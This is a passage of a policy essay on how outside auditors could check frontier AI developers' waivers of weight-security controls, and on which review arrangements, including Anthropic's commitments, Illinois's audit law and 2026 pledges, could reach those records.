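An auditor should first ask for every waiver that was open at any time in the past year, including those since closed, and every request the CISO refused. If the CISO has approved 60 requests and refused none, they may be discouraging bad requests before they are submitted, or they may be approving whatever is submitted. The auditor should export the list directly from the developer's records instead of accepting a spreadsheet prepared for the visit. If the waiver numbers jump from W-03 to W-07, the developer needs to explain what happened to the three in between.

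Reading every waiver in detail may take too long, so the auditor might want to sample. Suppose six of 60 waivers have a serious defect, such as a substitute control that no longer works. If the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of missing all six is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56 × 55) ≈ 0.32.

A sample of 25 reduces this to about 3%. Even that is too high for waivers that could expose a complete set of weights. There are probably only a few of these, so the auditor should examine them all and sample the rest. She should also read the whole register for substitute controls that depend on each other, as those in W-03 and W-07 do, because each waiver can look fine alone.

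The auditor should next test the substitutes. W-07 depends on an engineer who cuts the link after an alert, and in the developer's own drill she took 13 minutes. The auditor could repeat the drill without warning at three in the morning. If the engineer needs 40 minutes, 300 gigabytes, or 15% of the weights, leave at the slowed speed. A second drill could send dummy data just below the alert's threshold to see whether the analyst notices the next day. The auditor should also check the analyst's records for weekends and holidays, when a daily check is most likely to lapse.

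To check authority, the auditor should compare each signature with the developer's rules on who may accept that level of risk, and confirm that the signer didn't also request the waiver. The auditor should also compare the signing date with the system logs, which show when the weights first arrived on the cluster. If they arrived on 20 November and the CISO signed on 1 December, the developer kept them there for eleven days without permission. Similarly, the Social Security Administration apparently moved its data before authorizing the new system. When a waiver has expired, the auditor should test the original control, because someone may have closed the record without finishing the repair.

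These checks cover only the gaps the developer wrote down. To find a gap that nobody noticed, like Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters, the auditor must start from the machines. Cloud bills and purchase records show which clusters exist, including any the security team has forgotten. The auditor can pick some of these clusters at random, ask an administrator acting alone to try to copy a dummy file from each, and look for a waiver wherever the copy succeeds.

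The results also allow a rough estimate of how many gaps remain unrecorded. Suppose the register lists 60 gaps, and the auditor's own tests find 20, of which 15 are in the register. The developer has recorded three-quarters of what the auditor found. If the same fraction holds elsewhere, the true total is about

60 ÷ 0.75 = 80,

so about 20 gaps have no waiver. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. The method assumes that unrecorded gaps are as easy for the auditor to find as recorded ones, which is optimistic, so 20 is more likely to be too low than too high.

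The auditor should compare this year's policy with last year's. If the developer has removed or narrowed a rule, she should test whether any system would have failed the old version.

### Which existing reviews could do this?

No outside review of frontier developers appears to include this kind of audit, but several existing or promised arrangements could provide parts of it.

| Arrangement | Status | Does it reach waiver records? |
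|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | A commitment in its current policy | Possibly, but it does not judge outcomes |
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | A commitment in its current policy, mandatory only in limited cases | It reaches the report, but not necessarily the records behind it |
| Illinois's audits | Law, with audits from 2028 | Probably, if the waiver conflicts with the published framework |
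| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 | Unclear |
| The White House accord's outside auditor | A voluntary agreement signed in September 2026 | Unclear |

Anthropic commits to having a third party assess, about once a year, whether it has followed the main procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The review focuses on procedure, "not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might confirm that Anthropic tracked a missing control and mentioned it in a Risk Report without checking whether the substitute control worked. The policy has no procedure for waivers, so the reviewer would also have no rules on signatures or expiry to check them against. The commitment doesn't include publishing the review.

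The external review of Risk Reports examines more of the substance. Reviewers comment publicly on Anthropic's reasoning, risk assessment and redactions. Anthropic may remove material from their copy of the report only where the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it. A reviewer of the August 2026 report could therefore presumably have read the hidden caveats on six of its ten weight-security controls, and could have asked Anthropic whether any of those caveats was an open waiver. Anthropic expects to spend some time on such questions, but it doesn't promise access to the underlying records.

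The rules for choosing a reviewer are fairly strict. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. But the review comes late. The reviewer gets the report within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment, so a thief could exploit a gap well before the reviewer raised it. Anthropic wants to move toward finishing the review before the board and the trust look at the report.

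Anthropic must arrange this review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Only a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research can meet the first condition, and the company doesn't appear to have declared that any of its models has. The trust can request a review at any time, which is probably the more useful route for now. Six hidden caveats about the protection of the weights would be a good reason to request one.

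### Illinois will ask for the rationale

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is, as written, the strongest of these arrangements. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the act's mandatory audits the most significant departure from the California and New York laws. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings.

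The audit provisions would probably cover the waiver on the faulty cluster, though they don't mention waivers. The auditor checks compliance with a section of the Act that requires the developer to follow its own published framework. If the developer promised two-person approval everywhere in that framework, the cluster deviates from it. The auditor must describe material deviations and explain their rationale, and waiver W-03 is the obvious place to find it. She must also assess the developer's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers the senior people responsible for them, which could easily include who may sign a waiver.

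A vague framework would weaken the audit considerably, because the auditor might see no deviation and have no reason to ask for the waiver. The Act's duty to explain deviations applies to material ones, so an auditor could leave out a waiver that she considered minor, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) summarises the duty as an explanation of "each deviation". A yearly audit can't catch a 90-day gap until it has closed, unless the auditor happens to arrive while it is open.

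Illinois may also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act, but only if the federal text requires substantially equivalent audits.

### Two promises from September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so whatever others did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match this. An evaluator working inside the company could read W-03 before the weights go onto the cluster, which no annual auditor can do. That depends on whether she can open the waiver register, talk to the security team and publish an objection. By early October, neither company appeared to have publicly settled those terms. An evaluator whose job is to test what models can do might never hear about a faulty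 storage system.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor of internal controls would want to know how a company approves exceptions to them, and could sensibly report this to the board committee. But public descriptions of the accord don't mention waivers. Illinois's auditor has a legal right to request documents, whereas the accord is legally unenforceable, so a signatory could presumably limit its auditor's job as narrowly as it liked.

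### Keeping the list away from thieves

A complete register of waivers would give a thief much of the information needed to steal the weights. It lists the cluster, the missing control and the date by which the gap is due to be closed. W-07 even includes the threshold below which no alert is triggered. The developer therefore has a good reason to keep the register secret, but that secrecy can also hide a badly run waiver process.

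Private review deals with most of this problem. Illinois lets a developer require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, and lets it restrict note-taking and copying. If state officials obtain the unredacted audit report or the auditor's working papers, the Act exempts them from freedom of information requests. These precautions are sensible, particularly if a few audit firms end up serving all the large developers.

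But an auditor who takes nothing away can't tell next year whether the developer has altered last year's records. She could solve this by keeping a *hash* of the register, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing even one date in the file produces a different string, and the string doesn't reveal the file's contents. If the developer sent her a new hash every week, she could also show that a waiver dated 1 December was in the register that week and wasn't added after a later incident.

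With private review, the public must still trust the auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays. Published counts, like those federal agencies must give for their secret AI uses, allow a partial check. A developer could disclose that it has six open waivers for weight security, that an outsider has tested four of the substitutes, that the oldest waiver is 210 days old, and that two have been renewed more than once. An outsider could see whether the backlog was growing, and a board member might ask why one waiver had lasted 210 days. The developer should count each missing control on each system, because if it counts forms, it can put six gaps on one form and report a single waiver.

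Outsiders can't tell from counts of waivers whether the decisions were sensible. To let them judge, a developer could publish each waiver in full, perhaps a year after engineers have closed the gap. Other developers could then learn which substitute controls had failed. Some details would have to stay secret for longer, because the same switches or storage system might still be in use elsewhere. Starting the delay when the gap closes also gives the developer an incentive to keep a waiver open, since it would then never be published. Starting the delay when the waiver is signed would avoid this, and the auditor could decide each year whether an open waiver still needs to be kept secret.

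Developers should probably start with private review and public counts, which they could introduce within months and without a new law. Delayed publication can wait until the first few audits have shown how much of the information in an old waiver a thief could still use.
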